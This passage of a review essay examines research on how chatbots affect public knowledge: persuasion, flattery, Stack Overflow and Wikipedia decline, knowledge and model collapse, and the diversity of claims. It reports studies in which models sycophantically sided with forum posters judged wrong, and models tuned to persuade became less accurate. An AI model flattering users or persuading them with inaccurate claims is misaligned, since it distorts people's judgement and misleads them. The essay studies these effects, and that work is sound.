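The study gives good evidence that the conversations didn't make people better at spotting fakes, although many thought they had improved. About a quarter of participants began as sceptics and later said the chatbot had taught them something. The students in the Turkish trial similarly misjudged their own learning.

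### Slanted summaries and flattery

Chatbots can change opinions without stating anything false. *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026) reports an experiment, published in *PNAS Nexus*, with 1,912 Americans. They read about a 1919 general strike in Seattle and student protests in 1968, both little-known events. Some read the Wikipedia entries and others read summaries GPT-4o wrote in response to a neutral request. Both versions were accurate. Afterwards, those who read GPT-4o's summaries averaged 3.57 on related political questions, compared with 3.47 for those who read Wikipedia, on a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

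A tenth of a point is a small shift, and it isn't in itself damage to knowledge, since a more liberal view of strikes is not a factual error. Daniel Karell, one of the researchers, suggests that such effects could accumulate over many uses. Ten summaries could then move a reader by a whole point, but the later ones might equally add nothing. The researchers chose obscure events because they expected little effect on subjects where people already hold firm views. They measured opinions only once, so the shift may have faded within days.

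Flattery could do more harm to judgement, because the user supplies the mistake and the chatbot confirms it. *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket*, a United Nations University article, describes a study by Cheng, Jurafsky and colleagues in *Science*. They gave 11 models 2,000 posts from an online forum. Readers there had unanimously judged each poster to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. In two experiments with 1,604 people, those who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering chatbot became more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologise. They rated it as no less objective than one that didn't flatter, and were more inclined to use it again.

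These effects followed a single conversation about a quarrel, so they don't show whether flattery also strengthens false beliefs about history or medicine. UNU describes a mathematical model by Chandra and colleagues in which flattery can strengthen false beliefs even in a perfectly rational user. To see how, suppose someone gives a theory a 10% chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 9, and assumes that a chatbot is 1.5 times as likely to agree with a true theory as with a false one. Each agreement should then multiply the odds by 1.5. After ten agreements, the odds are 1.5¹⁰ / 9, or about 6.4 to 1, and the person is 86% sure. But if the chatbot would have agreed whether or not the theory was true, its replies were not evidence, and the person's estimate should still be 10%.

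Real users can discount what a chatbot says if it always agrees with them. In Chandra and colleagues' model, knowing about the flattery makes users less likely to spiral into false beliefs but doesn't remove the risk. Restricting the chatbot to true statements also only reduces the risk, because it can still select the truths that suit the user. No people took part, so the model shows that such a spiral is possible but not how often one occurs.

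### Conversations that might weaken judgement

Records of real conversations can show how often chatbots behave in such ways outside experiments. In *Who's in Charge?*, published in early 2026, Anthropic's researchers used software to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude for ones that could distort a user's view of reality, replace the user's own value judgements or lead the user to act against those judgements. Fewer than one in a thousand had severe potential to do any of these. Rates were higher on personal subjects such as relationships, and rose over the period covered. Users tended to rate these conversations more favourably than others, which fits the preference for flattery in the *Science* experiments.

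Even a low rate can affect many people when so many use chatbots, but the study measures only potential harm, because nobody tested users' beliefs before and after their conversations. Someone who writes that the neighbours are spying on them may have believed it for years, and a log that ends with the chatbot agreeing doesn't show whether the belief grew stronger. The rise over time could also reflect changes in who uses Claude and what they talk about.

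### False beliefs that chatbots reduced

Some of the best-controlled experiments on belief found a benefit. In 2024, Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked about 2,000 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence for it. A chatbot then responded to each person's reasons, while a control group discussed an unrelated subject. Belief in the theory fell by about a fifth, and the reduction was still there two months later. Rani and colleagues add that the effect disappeared in follow-up work when the chatbot tried to persuade people without counterevidence. This suggests people were responding to facts, not merely deferring to a machine.

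This result is compatible with the month-long news study, because a conversation can correct one belief for months without making the person better at judging new claims. The correction is still a gain for public knowledge.

Chatbots also seem able to inform people about ordinary political questions. In the UK AISI experiment, they did so about as well as a search engine, on topics covering climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19 policy. But Metaxa and Engler cite other research suggesting that people may learn less deeply from a chatbot's summary than from searching the web, so a test weeks later might have favoured the search group.

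A chatbot built to inform voters may do better than either. Stanford's *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* describes a preregistered trial with 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas during the 2024 election. Some used an AI voter guide that drew on data from Ballotpedia, a nonpartisan encyclopedia of American politics, while the others used whatever source they preferred. Users of the guide chose candidates who matched their own policy preferences more closely and felt less hostility towards the other party. They also rated the guide as accurate, but the flattery experiments show why such ratings are weak evidence. The closer match with candidates is more convincing because it doesn't depend on users' opinions of the guide.

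Chatbots' ability to change minds can also spread errors. Metaxa and Engler cite a test of 19 models on more than 700 political issues, in which models persuaded people mainly by including many factual claims in their messages. Training and instructions that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. A chatbot that can talk someone out of a conspiracy theory by listing facts could probably also instil a false belief if its claims were merely plausible.

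### The missing panel

All these experiments chose the subject for the participants, and none lasted longer than a few months. The missing study would follow the same several thousand adults for years as they use chatbots normally. Participants would let researchers log what the chatbots tell them and would take tests without assistance every few months.

| What to measure | How | Sign of damage |
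|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | Questions on subjects that participants have and haven't asked chatbots about | More wrong answers, especially ones that match a chatbot's errors |
| Confidence | A rating from 0 to 100% with each answer | Confidence rises while accuracy doesn't |
| Checking habits | Logs of which sources people open, and a task whose cited source contradicts the answer | Fewer people open the source or notice the problem |

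Researchers should measure confidence separately from accuracy, because a person who is wrong but unsure may look the answer up. Someone who averages 90% confidence and gets 70% of the questions right is overconfident by 20 points. If chatbots raised that person's accuracy to 75% and confidence to 98%, the person would know more but be overconfident by 23 points, and would see less reason to check.

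A general knowledge quiz would miss most of the chatbot's errors. If a participant asks five factual questions a week and 2% of the answers are wrong, that person receives about five wrong answers a year, and a standard set of 20 questions is unlikely to cover any of them. But a panel of 5,000 such participants would receive about 26,000 a year. Researchers could find a sample of these in the logs and later ask each recipient about the same fact, in a plain question that doesn't mention the chatbot.

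The researchers could compare these people with participants who asked the same question and happened to get the right answer. Because chatbots' replies vary at random, this comes close to an experiment. The comparison wouldn't work for questions that a chatbot always gets wrong. For those, the researchers would need people who had asked a different chatbot or none, and such people may differ in other ways. The researchers would also have to correct dangerous errors, such as a wrong drug dose, as soon as they found them, so they couldn't measure how long those beliefs would have lasted.

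Dropout is the most familiar problem with panels. A panel that tests its members every quarter and keeps 90% of them each time will have only 28% left after three years. The loss matters most if some kinds of people leave more often than others. Suppose half of the members check facts carefully and score 80, and the other half don't and score 60, for an average of 70. If half of the careless members leave, the average rises to 73 although nobody has learned anything. To limit this distortion, researchers can pay people to stay, compare the early scores of those who leave and those who remain, and ask a sample of the leavers to take one last test.

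People who are tested repeatedly remember questions, look up the answers afterwards and get used to the format, so their scores can rise while their knowledge outside the test declines. New questions solve part of this problem, though they may be easier or harder than the old ones. Researchers could also recruit a fresh group at every round and give it the same test. If long-standing members outscored similar newcomers, the gap would be an estimate of the effect of practice. Being logged may also make people more careful, so some members should take only the first and last tests, with no logging in between.

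Privacy may be the hardest limit, because chatbot logs contain details of illnesses, quarrels and employers' secrets. People who refuse to share their logs probably differ from those who agree, and may be more careful users. Logs from one company would also miss what the same person read in another chatbot or in a search summary. Software on the participant's own device could cover several products and send researchers only the subject of each question and its judgement of the answer. That would protect people better, but nobody could check the software's judgements against the original answers. One compromise is to let participants review a small random sample of their conversations, delete whatever they want to keep private and release the rest for people to check. The researchers would need to record how many conversations each person withheld, since people may be most reluctant to share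 the ones that influenced them most.

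## Are people still building the public sources that everyone relies on?

A programmer who asks a chatbot why a script crashes may get as good an answer as any forum could give, but the conversation stays with the company that runs the chatbot. Ten years ago, the same programmer might have asked on Stack Overflow, a public question-and-answer site for software developers. The reply could have helped anyone who later searched for the same error, and AI companies could have used it to train later language models.

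If millions of people ask chatbots questions in private, public sources could stop growing even when every answer is correct. Testing individual users would not reveal this for years, because they could keep doing well by relying on answers that other people wrote earlier.

### A model of knowledge collapse

In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) explain how such a decline could cause further decline. Their mathematical model has two kinds of knowledge. General knowledge, such as how a disease works, is useful to a whole community. Context-specific knowledge, such as a patient's symptoms, concerns one case. The model assumes that knowing the symptoms is worthless to a doctor who doesn't understand the disease.

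The same effort can produce knowledge that solves a person's own problem and knowledge that helps others. A developer who tracks down a rare bug fixes one program and also learns something that could help other developers. Almost all of the developer's reward comes from the fix, so the benefit to others has little effect on how hard they work. If an AI supplies the fix, the developer has less reason to investigate, and the community learns less.

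The model has five main quantities:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| X | The community's stock of general knowledge |
| e | The effort each person puts into learning |
| I | The number of people who pool what they learn |
| τ | The accuracy of the AI's advice on individual cases |
| d | How much the world changes between one period and the next |

The stock changes according to

1 / (next period's X) = 1 / (X + k × I × e) + d,

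where k converts effort into knowledge. Effort adds to the stock, and change in the world makes part of it out of date. Suppose that d is 0.25, the stock is 2 and everyone's effort together adds another 2. The sum is 4, and 1/4 + 0.25 = 1/2, so the next period's stock is 2 again. If AI advice halves people's effort, the stock drops to 1.71 in the next period and would eventually settle at about 1.56. But effort would not stay at half, because learning about one's own case is worth less when there is less general knowledge to apply to it.

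Whether the decline stops depends on the elasticity of effort, ε, which is the percentage by which people cut their effort when the reward for learning falls by 1%. When the stock, X, is very small, maintaining it takes effort proportional to X², but people choose effort proportional to X^(ε/2), so the stock recovers if ε is below 4 and shrinks towards zero if ε is above 4. Suppose people make just enough effort to maintain the stock, and then it halves. Maintaining it now takes a quarter of the effort. If ε is 2, people halve their effort, which is more than enough, but if ε is 6, they cut it to an eighth, which is too little.

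Below 4, more accurate AI still leaves a smaller stock of general knowledge, but a small stock can recover. Above 4, the community can end up with either a large stock or none, depending on where it starts. Once the AI's accuracy passes a critical level, the community always ends up with none. Better AI therefore helps people at first by giving better advice, but later harms them. Acemoglu and colleagues propose withholding the advice until general knowledge has recovered, then permanently capping its accuracy. In their model, pooling knowledge more widely always helps.

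### What the collapse depends on

Nobody knows whether real elasticities are above 4. Kallel and El Louadi call this the pivotal unknown in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (July 2026), their appraisal of the model. They expect elasticity to vary between fields, since licences, legal liability and reputation give doctors and lawyers reasons to keep learning even if a machine answers well. They suggest estimating it by comparing teams or firms that received AI assistants at different times.

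Such a study would be useful but would not show which side of the threshold of 4 a field is on. Kallel and El Louadi define elasticity as how effort responds to the AI's accuracy, whereas the threshold applies to how effort responds to the reward for learning. They also acknowledge that the study would measure public contributions rather than all effort, and short-term reactions, which might differ from long-term ones.

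They think the model's weakest assumption is that AI adds nothing to general knowledge. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, has given biologists new knowledge that anyone can use. In one extension of the model, Acemoglu and colleagues let AI add a steady flow of general knowledge. The stock of general knowledge then no longer falls to zero, although more accurate personal advice still reduces it. In another extension, AI also helps people pool what they learn, but the stock still falls to zero as the AI improves unless this benefit grows fast enough.

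The assumption that advice is worthless without general knowledge also seems too strong. A patient can recover by taking the right pill without knowing how it works. Someone or something has to know which pill is right, but in the model, an AI's advice can't replace that knowledge.

The model also leaves out the possibility that people put the effort they save into harder public contributions. Kallel and El Louadi cite workplace studies in which AI made customer-support agents and writers faster, but these studies don't show whether people spent the saved time on such contributions. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the people in each generation of the model are identical and that generations don't overlap, so older people can't pass on what they know.

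Kallel and El Louadi's other two objections are weaker evidence against a collapse. Earlier alarms about writing and printing proved exaggerated, but Kallel and El Louadi concede that AI may differ because it can replace reasoning as well as memory. Companies would resist making their products less accurate, which makes the proposed remedy impractical but doesn't make the damage less likely.

The appraisal also proposes testing whether AI advice gets worse in fields where people have stopped contributing. This test follows from Kallel and El Louadi's simplified version of the model. In the original equations, the AI's accuracy is fixed, so its advice could stay good while general knowledge disappeared.

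### Stack Overflow after ChatGPT

The best evidence for the first step, that people contribute less in public, comes from Stack Overflow. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) compared it with four similar sites from January 2022 to May 2023. Two were mathematics forums, chosen because ChatGPT was then poor at advanced mathematics. The other two were programming forums in Russian and Chinese, whose users could not officially access ChatGPT.

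Posts on Stack Overflow, meaning questions and answers together, fell by an average of 15% relative to the other sites in the six months after ChatGPT's release. By the end of April 2023 the gap had grown to about 25%. Questions alone fell by about 10% on average, though that estimate is less certain. (Kallel and El Louadi mistakenly describe the 25% as a fall in questions.)

The site was already shrinking, from about 110,000 weekly posts in 2016 to 60,000 in 2022, a loss of roughly 7,000 a year. Weekly posts then fell to 40,000 in six months. The comparison sites help separate this sudden fall from changes that affected all such forums. The estimate is probably too low, because some people in Russia and China got around the restrictions and some mathematicians used ChatGPT anyway.

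The comparison can't be extended to 2026. Good models have since become available in Russia and China and have improved greatly at mathematics, so the other sites no longer show what would have happened without chatbots. Recent counts of questions therefore describe the decline without showing how much of it chatbots caused:

| Month | New questions on Stack Overflow |
|---|---|
| March 2014 (peak) | 207,169 |
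| November 2022 (ChatGPT's release) | 109,120 |
| December 2024 | 17,915 |
| December 2025 | 4,166 |
| September 2026 | 969 |

These figures, from KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026), show a fall of 47% before ChatGPT and a further 99% since. The exact recent numbers are uncertain. For June 2026, KIberblick gives 1,705 questions, while PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) gives 1,076. Both counts leave out deleted questions, and moderators have had longer to delete old questions than new ones, so the true decline may be steeper.

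### Easy questions and hard ones

In the first six months, the fall in questions went beyond repetitive ones, whose loss would do little harm. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found no clear change in readers' votes on posts. Posts by people who had written between one and 100 before fell by about 22%, and posts by experts fell by about 15%. Posts by first-time posters, who tend to ask simpler questions, fell by only 8%. Duplicate questions made up an estimated 3% of posts, too few to explain a fall of 25%.

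*The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found a different pattern in later data, which ran to November 2025. A language model sorted 54,600 Python programming questions by difficulty. Basic questions fell from about 33% of the total before ChatGPT to 6.7% three years after its release, while advanced ones rose from 15% to 53.8%. Subjects with many existing questions, on which chatbots had plenty of training text, lost share to rarer ones.

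The number of advanced questions can fall even as their share rises. Han and colleagues also found that the number of questions across 30 programming languages was about 80% below its earlier trend by the end of the study. If Python questions fell by the same proportion, every 1,000 became 200. Advanced questions then fell from 150 to about 108, a drop of more than a quarter, and basic ones from about 335 to 13.

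This is a rough calculation, because it combines Python's shares with a total for many languages. The sorting is also uncertain. Four people labelled 324 questions to check the model, but the researchers kept only the 124 on which all four agreed, so the model's accuracy on borderline questions is unclear. The number of branches and loops in the code that people posted rose by about 5% relative to its earlier trend, which also suggests harder questions.

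The loss of easy questions could still matter, because beginners learn to contribute by handling simple problems and an expert who finds few questions to answer may leave. The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026) describes a University of Auckland study that followed 24,304 contributors for 17 months and found that those with high reputations were withdrawing at an accelerating rate. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, by contrast, found that experts' posts fell less than those of people with moderate experience. The findings may differ because the first study defines experts by reputation and the second by number of earlier posts.

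### Did the discussion move elsewhere?

In Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026), the share of surveyed developers who used AI tools rose from 44% in 2023 to 79% in 2025. Fewer questions are now asked on the site, but according to Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), the company's head of community said that people who predict the site's demise mistake a change in how people access knowledge for the disappearance of knowledge. The company has an interest in that view, but it could be right, because old answers remain online and developers may now discuss new problems on other sites.

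Han and colleagues cite research that found no comparable decline on Reddit, where people also come to socialise. Some programming discussions could have moved to Reddit, or to GitHub, where developers share and review code. Total activity on Reddit doesn't show whether any moved there.

Jiang (2026), in *Coding Alone?*, followed about 38,000 freelance developers on GitHub from 2019 to 2025. Before mid-2022, developers who produced more code in a given quarter also tended to comment, review and mention other people more. Afterwards this link weakened by about 44%. Among 237 survey respondents, the change coincided with when each said they had adopted AI. The link weakened more for discussions about troubleshooting and finding information, which a chatbot can easily replace, than for first contacts with new people.

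This makes it less likely that people simply moved to GitHub, but does not rule it out. Jiang measured how closely output and public discussion moved together, and that link would also weaken if people wrote far more code while the amount of public discussion stayed the same. The data leave out workplace chat and private code, where an answer could help colleagues without reaching the public.

A better test would start with problems instead of websites. Researchers could list 200 new error messages from software released this year, then check after one month and after six whether anyone had published a correct explanation anywhere. They would have to take the errors from the software itself, because forums include only problems that someone has already discussed. They could estimate a baseline from the dates on answers to similar errors in 2019. If most new errors still received a public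 answer, the empty forum would matter less. If the share fell from 80% to 40%, developers would have lost public explanations, a loss that a count of forum questions can't measure.

### Wikipedia's readers and editors

Page views are the easiest sign of change on Wikipedia to measure, but the least informative about its articles. In October 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs the encyclopedia, reported that human page views had fallen roughly 8% from the same months of 2024. The drop became visible only after the foundation improved its bot detection, because programs imitating human readers had inflated the earlier count. The foundation blamed search engines that answer questions directly, often using Wikipedia's text, and young people's preference for social video.

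Someone who reads a Wikipedia fact in a chatbot's answer benefits from the encyclopedia but doesn't see the edit button. If fewer people visit Wikipedia, fewer might eventually edit it, and errors could last longer, as they did on the little-read Scots Wikipedia.

Comparing topics gives better evidence about chatbots than total views do, because a general move to social video should affect articles whether or not a chatbot can replace them. A 2025 study by Lyu and colleagues, cited by Acemoglu and colleagues, found that people read and wrote less on Wikipedia in areas where ChatGPT was a good substitute. Han and colleagues likewise report that growth in views and edits stalled, especially for content that AI could readily supply. These comparisons can miss harm that affects all topics equally, and they don't show whether articles became worse.

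Researchers should track readers, edits, newcomers and quality separately, because each can fall for harmless reasons:

| Measure | What a fall could mean besides damage | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Questions on a forum | Repeated questions disappear, or people ask on another site | See whether new problems still get a correct public answer |
| Wikipedia page views | People read the same facts elsewhere, or bots no longer inflate the count | Ask a sample of people where they found a fact |
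| Wikipedia edits | Editors have less vandalism to undo, or mature articles need fewer changes | Measure how long known errors survive |
| New Wikipedia editors | Fewer people register to advertise something | Count newcomers who still edit a year later |
| Ratings of article quality | Raters become stricter, or new articles cover obscure subjects | Have people rate old and new versions without knowing the dates |
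| Share of text that people wrote unaided | Authors use AI to translate or correct grammar | Check facts in both kinds of text |

A decline in recruitment can also be hard to see in the number of active editors. Suppose Wikipedia has 1,000 active editors, and each year 100 leave and 100 join. If recruitment falls by 40%, to 60 a year, the total falls by only 4% in the first year.

### How much new text do machines write?

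A public source can keep growing if AI replaces the missing contributors. Researchers estimate how much text AI writes by using detectors, which check whether a passage resembles a model's writing, or by counting words that models overuse.

In 2024, Creston Brooks and colleagues ran two AI-text detectors on new Wikipedia articles. They set each detector to flag 1% of articles from before GPT-3.5, which were very unlikely to be written by a chatbot. The detectors flagged more than 5% of new English articles. The correction used earlier for invented references can also estimate the true share of machine-written articles. If a detector flags 5% of all articles, wrongly flags 1% of human-written ones and catches 80% of machine-written ones, the true share is (5 − 1) / (80 − 1), or about 5%. If it catches only 40%, the true share is about 10%.

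The false alarm rate may rise above 1% if people who read a lot of chatbot text pick up its phrases, because a detector would then flag more human writing. However, editors who rewrite a chatbot's draft make machine-written text harder to detect.

Researchers can use word counts to estimate how common chatbot use is without judging individual documents. Suppose "delve" appeared in 0.1% of scientific abstracts before chatbots and appears in 2.1% now. If nothing else made the word more popular, authors used a chatbot on at least 2% of abstracts. The true figure is higher because most chatbot text does not contain "delve", so researchers combine many such words. They also need to estimate how common these words would be without chatbots, because a new research topic or a fashion in writing can make words more common.

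Nettasinghe and Zhao (2026), in *Dynamics of Human-AI Collective Knowledge on the Web*, cite an estimate, based on writing style, that authors used language models to draft or polish 13.5% of biomedical submissions in 2024. The estimate mentioned earlier in the discussion of quotation errors is far higher, at 89% of papers published at the end of 2025. AI use has grown, but the two estimates may also count different things. An estimate that includes light editing will be much higher than one that counts only whole passages written by AI.

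Neither kind of estimate measures how much of the text is false. A researcher may use a chatbot to translate an accurate paper, and people can make false claims without AI. Suppose 4% of claims on a website are wrong when people write everything. If AI then writes 40% of the site, the overall error rate falls to 3.6% when AI's error rate is 3%, but rises to 4.8% when AI's error rate is 6%.

### Quantity and quality together

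Nettasinghe and Zhao's model, published in January 2026, shows why researchers have to measure a source's size and quality together. It tracks five quantities: the size of a public archive, its average quality, the AI's skill, the skill of the people who use the archive, and how many questions they ask the AI. People and AI both add material to the archive, and a "gate", such as peer review or Wikipedia's editors, determines how much of the AI's material gets in.

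In one simulation, a stricter gate on contributions made the archive smaller but better, and the AI trained on it improved. In another, the gate was looser and AI contributed far more than people did. The archive grew slightly, but its quality fell quickly and people's skill stopped improving. When people also learned more from the AI than from the archive, everything got worse except the number of questions, which rose sharply because less skilled people needed more help.

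In the model, the highest skill that people can reach depends on the archive's size multiplied by its quality. Some invented numbers show what this means:

| Archive | Items | Quality | Size × quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1,000 | 90% | 900 |
| Smaller but better | 950 | 96% | 912 |
| Larger but worse | 1,100 | 75% | 825 |

Counting only the items would give the wrong answer for both changes. The clearest sign of real loss is an archive that shrinks or barely grows while its quality falls. If size falls and quality rises, the result depends on which changes more. An archive of 500 perfect items would still score only 500.

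A simple product is still a crude measure because it counts every item equally. A thousand accurate articles about celebrities can't replace a missing page on a common medicine, so researchers should weight items by how much people need them. The simulations show what could happen under chosen settings but don't estimate how likely each outcome is.

Nettasinghe and Zhao fitted part of the model to Wikipedia, using data from the 33 months before ChatGPT's release and the 33 months after. The estimated effect of AI on the number of new pages rose from almost nothing to 0.96, while the coefficient for human contributions fell from 0.70 to 0.22. They interpret this as a shift from human to AI contributions. However, they used Wikipedia's page views to stand in for questions put to AI and did not look for AI-written text, so the result shows only that the number of new pages came to follow page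 views more closely and the number of active editors less closely. Other changes could have caused that. They also assumed how quality changes instead of measuring it, so the fit can't show whether Wikipedia got worse.

The number of posts on Stack Overflow has clearly fallen, but there is little evidence on their quality. Votes held steady until mid-2023 and later questions became harder, but neither shows whether the answers are correct and current. The existing archive will lose value if nobody updates it. Nettasinghe and Zhao assume that half of public knowledge about software becomes obsolete in about two and a half years. At that rate, only a quarter of today's answers would still be useful in five years, and developers would depend on whatever explanations people or AI systems had published elsewhere.

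## Are ideas and sources becoming more alike?

A public source can stay large, current and accurate while containing fewer different things to learn. Knowledge diversity means how many distinct claims, sources or ideas are in circulation and how evenly they occur.

Losing diversity can do harm even if every remaining statement is true. A doctor who is always given the same five common causes for a fever will be right about most patients but miss the rare disease. A minority's account of a war can disappear from view without anyone refuting it. Researchers can also stop pursuing alternative lines of research, as in the monocultures described earlier, and fewer people then challenge shared mistakes.

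Convergence is often good, as when doctors came to agree that smoking causes cancer. It counts as damage only when it pushes out true claims or ideas that are still worth testing.

### Knowledge collapse

*AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (Peterson, 2024) explains how AI answers that are easy to get and mostly sound could narrow what a society knows. It defines knowledge collapse as a progressive narrowing of the information available to people, and of what they think is available or worth seeking. The second part matters because people won't use an archive if they assume it contains nothing of value.

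Peterson's simulation represents knowledge as a bell-shaped curve, with common ideas in the middle and rare ones in the tails. In each round, 25 simulated people can take a sample from the whole curve, take a cheaper AI sample, or do nothing. The AI sample comes only from within 0.75 standard deviations of the average, which leaves out a little under half of the curve. The 100 most recent samples make up public knowledge. People earn more if their sample moves public knowledge closer to the true curve, and they learn from earlier rounds which kind of sample earns more.

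On a scale from 0 to 1, the distance between public knowledge and the truth after nine generations is 0.09 if AI samples cost the same as full ones, 0.22 if they cost 20% less and 0.40 if they cost half as much.

People in the simulation can prevent the collapse. Rare knowledge becomes more valuable when few people look for it, and people who are quick to notice this go back to sampling the whole curve. Little is lost if the AI covers everything within two standard deviations of the average. Even with an AI that covers less, the damage stops growing unless new generations arrive that mistake the knowledge they inherit for the full range. A "generation" can also be a step in a chain of AI use. Someone might read an AI summary of an AI-written article that drew on Wikipedia pages edited with AI, all in the same week.

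The distances depend on settings Peterson chose, and Peterson calls the curve a metaphor. The simulation also assumes that the public absorbs every sample without judging it. Its main contribution is to separate narrowing from a loss of effort. People in the simulation can keep learning but learn more of the same things, whereas people in the model by Acemoglu and colleagues learn less.

### When models learn from models

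Model collapse is a separate problem that affects AI systems trained on text that earlier systems wrote. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) describes an early stage, when a model loses information about rare cases, and a late stage, when its output varies little and hardly resembles the original data.

Chance alone can make rare facts disappear. Suppose a fact appears in one document in 1,000, and each new model is trained only on 1,000 documents written by the previous one. The probability that none of those documents contains the fact is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. Once the fact is gone, later models cannot recover it. A fact that appears in one document in ten is almost certain to survive the same step.

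Shumailov and colleagues trained successive generations of OPT-125m, a small language model, on the previous generation's continuations of Wikipedia text. The models became worse at predicting real text and began to write things that the original model would never have produced. In an example that Peterson reprints, the ninth generation continued a passage about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with different-coloured tails. But when the researchers kept a random 10% of the original data in each round, performance fell only slightly.

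Later researchers disagree about how much protection real data gives. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) concluded that models avoid collapse if synthetic text accumulates alongside real text instead of replacing it. But *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) found that, in a simplified mathematical setting, even 1% synthetic data can stop larger training sets from improving a model. In practical training tests, *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) found that mixtures of synthetic and original web text consistently beat synthetic text alone. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) also tested different proportions on a large scale, but for only one round, so it can't show what accumulates over many rounds.

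Some of the disagreement is about definitions. *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) found eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers. In one experiment, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. One team called this collapse because the error had risen, and another said it was not collapse, since the error had stopped rising.

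Schaeffer and colleagues think developers can readily avoid the catastrophic versions, because developers keep their real data from one model to the next. The researchers take the loss of rare cases more seriously. An average score could easily hide that loss. If one test question in 100 concerns a rare fact, and a model's accuracy on such questions falls from 80% to 40%, its overall score drops by only 0.4 percentage points.

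Knowledge collapse can happen without model collapse, because people could settle for a narrow range of answers from a model that never deteriorates. A deteriorating model would also do little harm to public knowledge if people still read the original sources.

### Counting distinct claims

Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, measured how much models' answers vary. In the revised version of the study, they tested 27 models released between late 2022 and 2025. They gave the models 200 differently worded requests (for an essay, for example) on each of 155 topics, most of them historical events and public figures from 12 countries. The models produced 1.7 million responses.

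A language model split the responses into about 70 million claims. Software then grouped the claims by meaning, treating two as the same if each implied the other. "The Berlin Wall fell in 1989" and "1989 was the year the Berlin Wall came down" would count as one claim made twice.

The researchers scored each set of claims with Hill-Shannon diversity, an index that ecologists use to measure the variety of species:

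D = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the share of all statements that make claim i. The table compares two invented sets of 100 statements, each containing ten distinct claims.

| | Spread evenly | Dominated by one |
|---|---|---|
| Statements making the most common claim | 10 | 91 |
| Statements making each of the other nine | 10 | 1 |
| Distinct claims | 10 | 10 |
| Diversity index | 10 | 1.65 |

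In the even set, every share is 0.1, so the sum is −ln 0.1, or 2.303, and e^2.303 is 10. In the other set, the common claim contributes 0.91 × 0.094 and the nine rare ones together contribute 0.09 × 4.605. The total is 0.50, and e^0.50 is 1.65. The second set is therefore less varied than two equally common claims would be, although both sets contain ten claims.

Samples of equal size would understate the variety of the more varied sources, because they would miss more of those sources' rare claims. Wright and colleagues therefore trimmed the samples until each covered a similar estimated share of the claims its source would make.

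GPT-5 was the most varied model, with an average score of 2,621, but the top 40 Google results for each topic scored 3,110, which is 18.7% higher. The real gap is probably larger, since the sample of web pages was less complete. Still, scores rose from version to version in every model family except Qwen, with the largest gains in GPT-5 and Gemma 3. This contradicts the idea that chatbots' answers are steadily narrowing.

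Models that answered from memory had an estimated average diversity score of 940, and giving them search results added about 657 points. Small models scored about 219 points higher than medium-sized ones, and large models 186 points lower. Wright and colleagues suspect that large models memorise more and so repeat the same material.

Another possible reason is that small models make more mistakes. The index doesn't measure accuracy, so a model that invents a new date every time would score higher than one that always gives the right date. Wright and colleagues acknowledge that diversity has to be considered alongside accuracy. Rising scores are good news only if most of the additional claims are true, and the researchers did not test this.

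Search results helped most on general subjects and on topics from a few countries, including the United States, India and France. The models gained more from a country's search results when those results were more varied (a correlation of 0.73). The researchers searched from the United States, which may have under-represented pages from elsewhere.

The study also compared the models' claims with Wikipedia articles in English and in the local language for eight countries. The answers reflected the English articles significantly more in five countries and did not favour the local ones in any. All the questions were in English, and most people who ask in English would not have read the Thai or Turkish article before chatbots either. There would be a loss if people who used to read local sources switched to chatbot answers based on English ones.

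### Would a variety of models help?

If language models learn from one another's output, several different models might preserve more knowledge than a single dominant one. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, tested this with groups of one, two, four and sixteen small models. They divided the same Wikipedia text evenly among the models in each group. After training, the models wrote new text, which the researchers pooled, shuffled and redistributed as the next round's training data. They repeated this for ten rounds and measured how well the models predicted real Wikipedia text.

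The single model did best at first because it had the most real text to learn from, but it deteriorated quickly. The groups of four had the best average over all ten rounds. The group of sixteen started badly but improved, and with a larger model and more data, it did best over ten rounds. Replacing 10% of the synthetic text with real text in each round narrowed the differences between groups, but the advantage of variety still grew with the number of rounds.

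Hodel and West's explanation is that a model learns little from text like its own, whereas another model's output can supply something it lacks. Splitting the data also exposes each model to less bad text in later rounds, but their follow-up analyses suggest that this can't explain the whole benefit.

The experiment measures how well small models predict text, which is only distantly related to what people know. The models in a group also learned from separate texts at the start, while the leading commercial models train on much of the same web. Four chatbot companies may therefore provide much less variety than Hodel and West's four models did, especially since more accurate models tend to share more of their errors.

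### Do scientists study a narrower range of topics?

Scientific papers record what scientists chose to study, so researchers can check that work directly. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature* in January 2026) analysed 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025. A language model identified 310,957 of them as research that had used AI, based on their titles and abstracts.

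The study mainly covers older machine learning, such as programs that classify images or find patterns in measurements, rather than chatbots. Its results for generative AI start in 2023 and are preliminary. It also misses scientists who used a chatbot without mentioning it.

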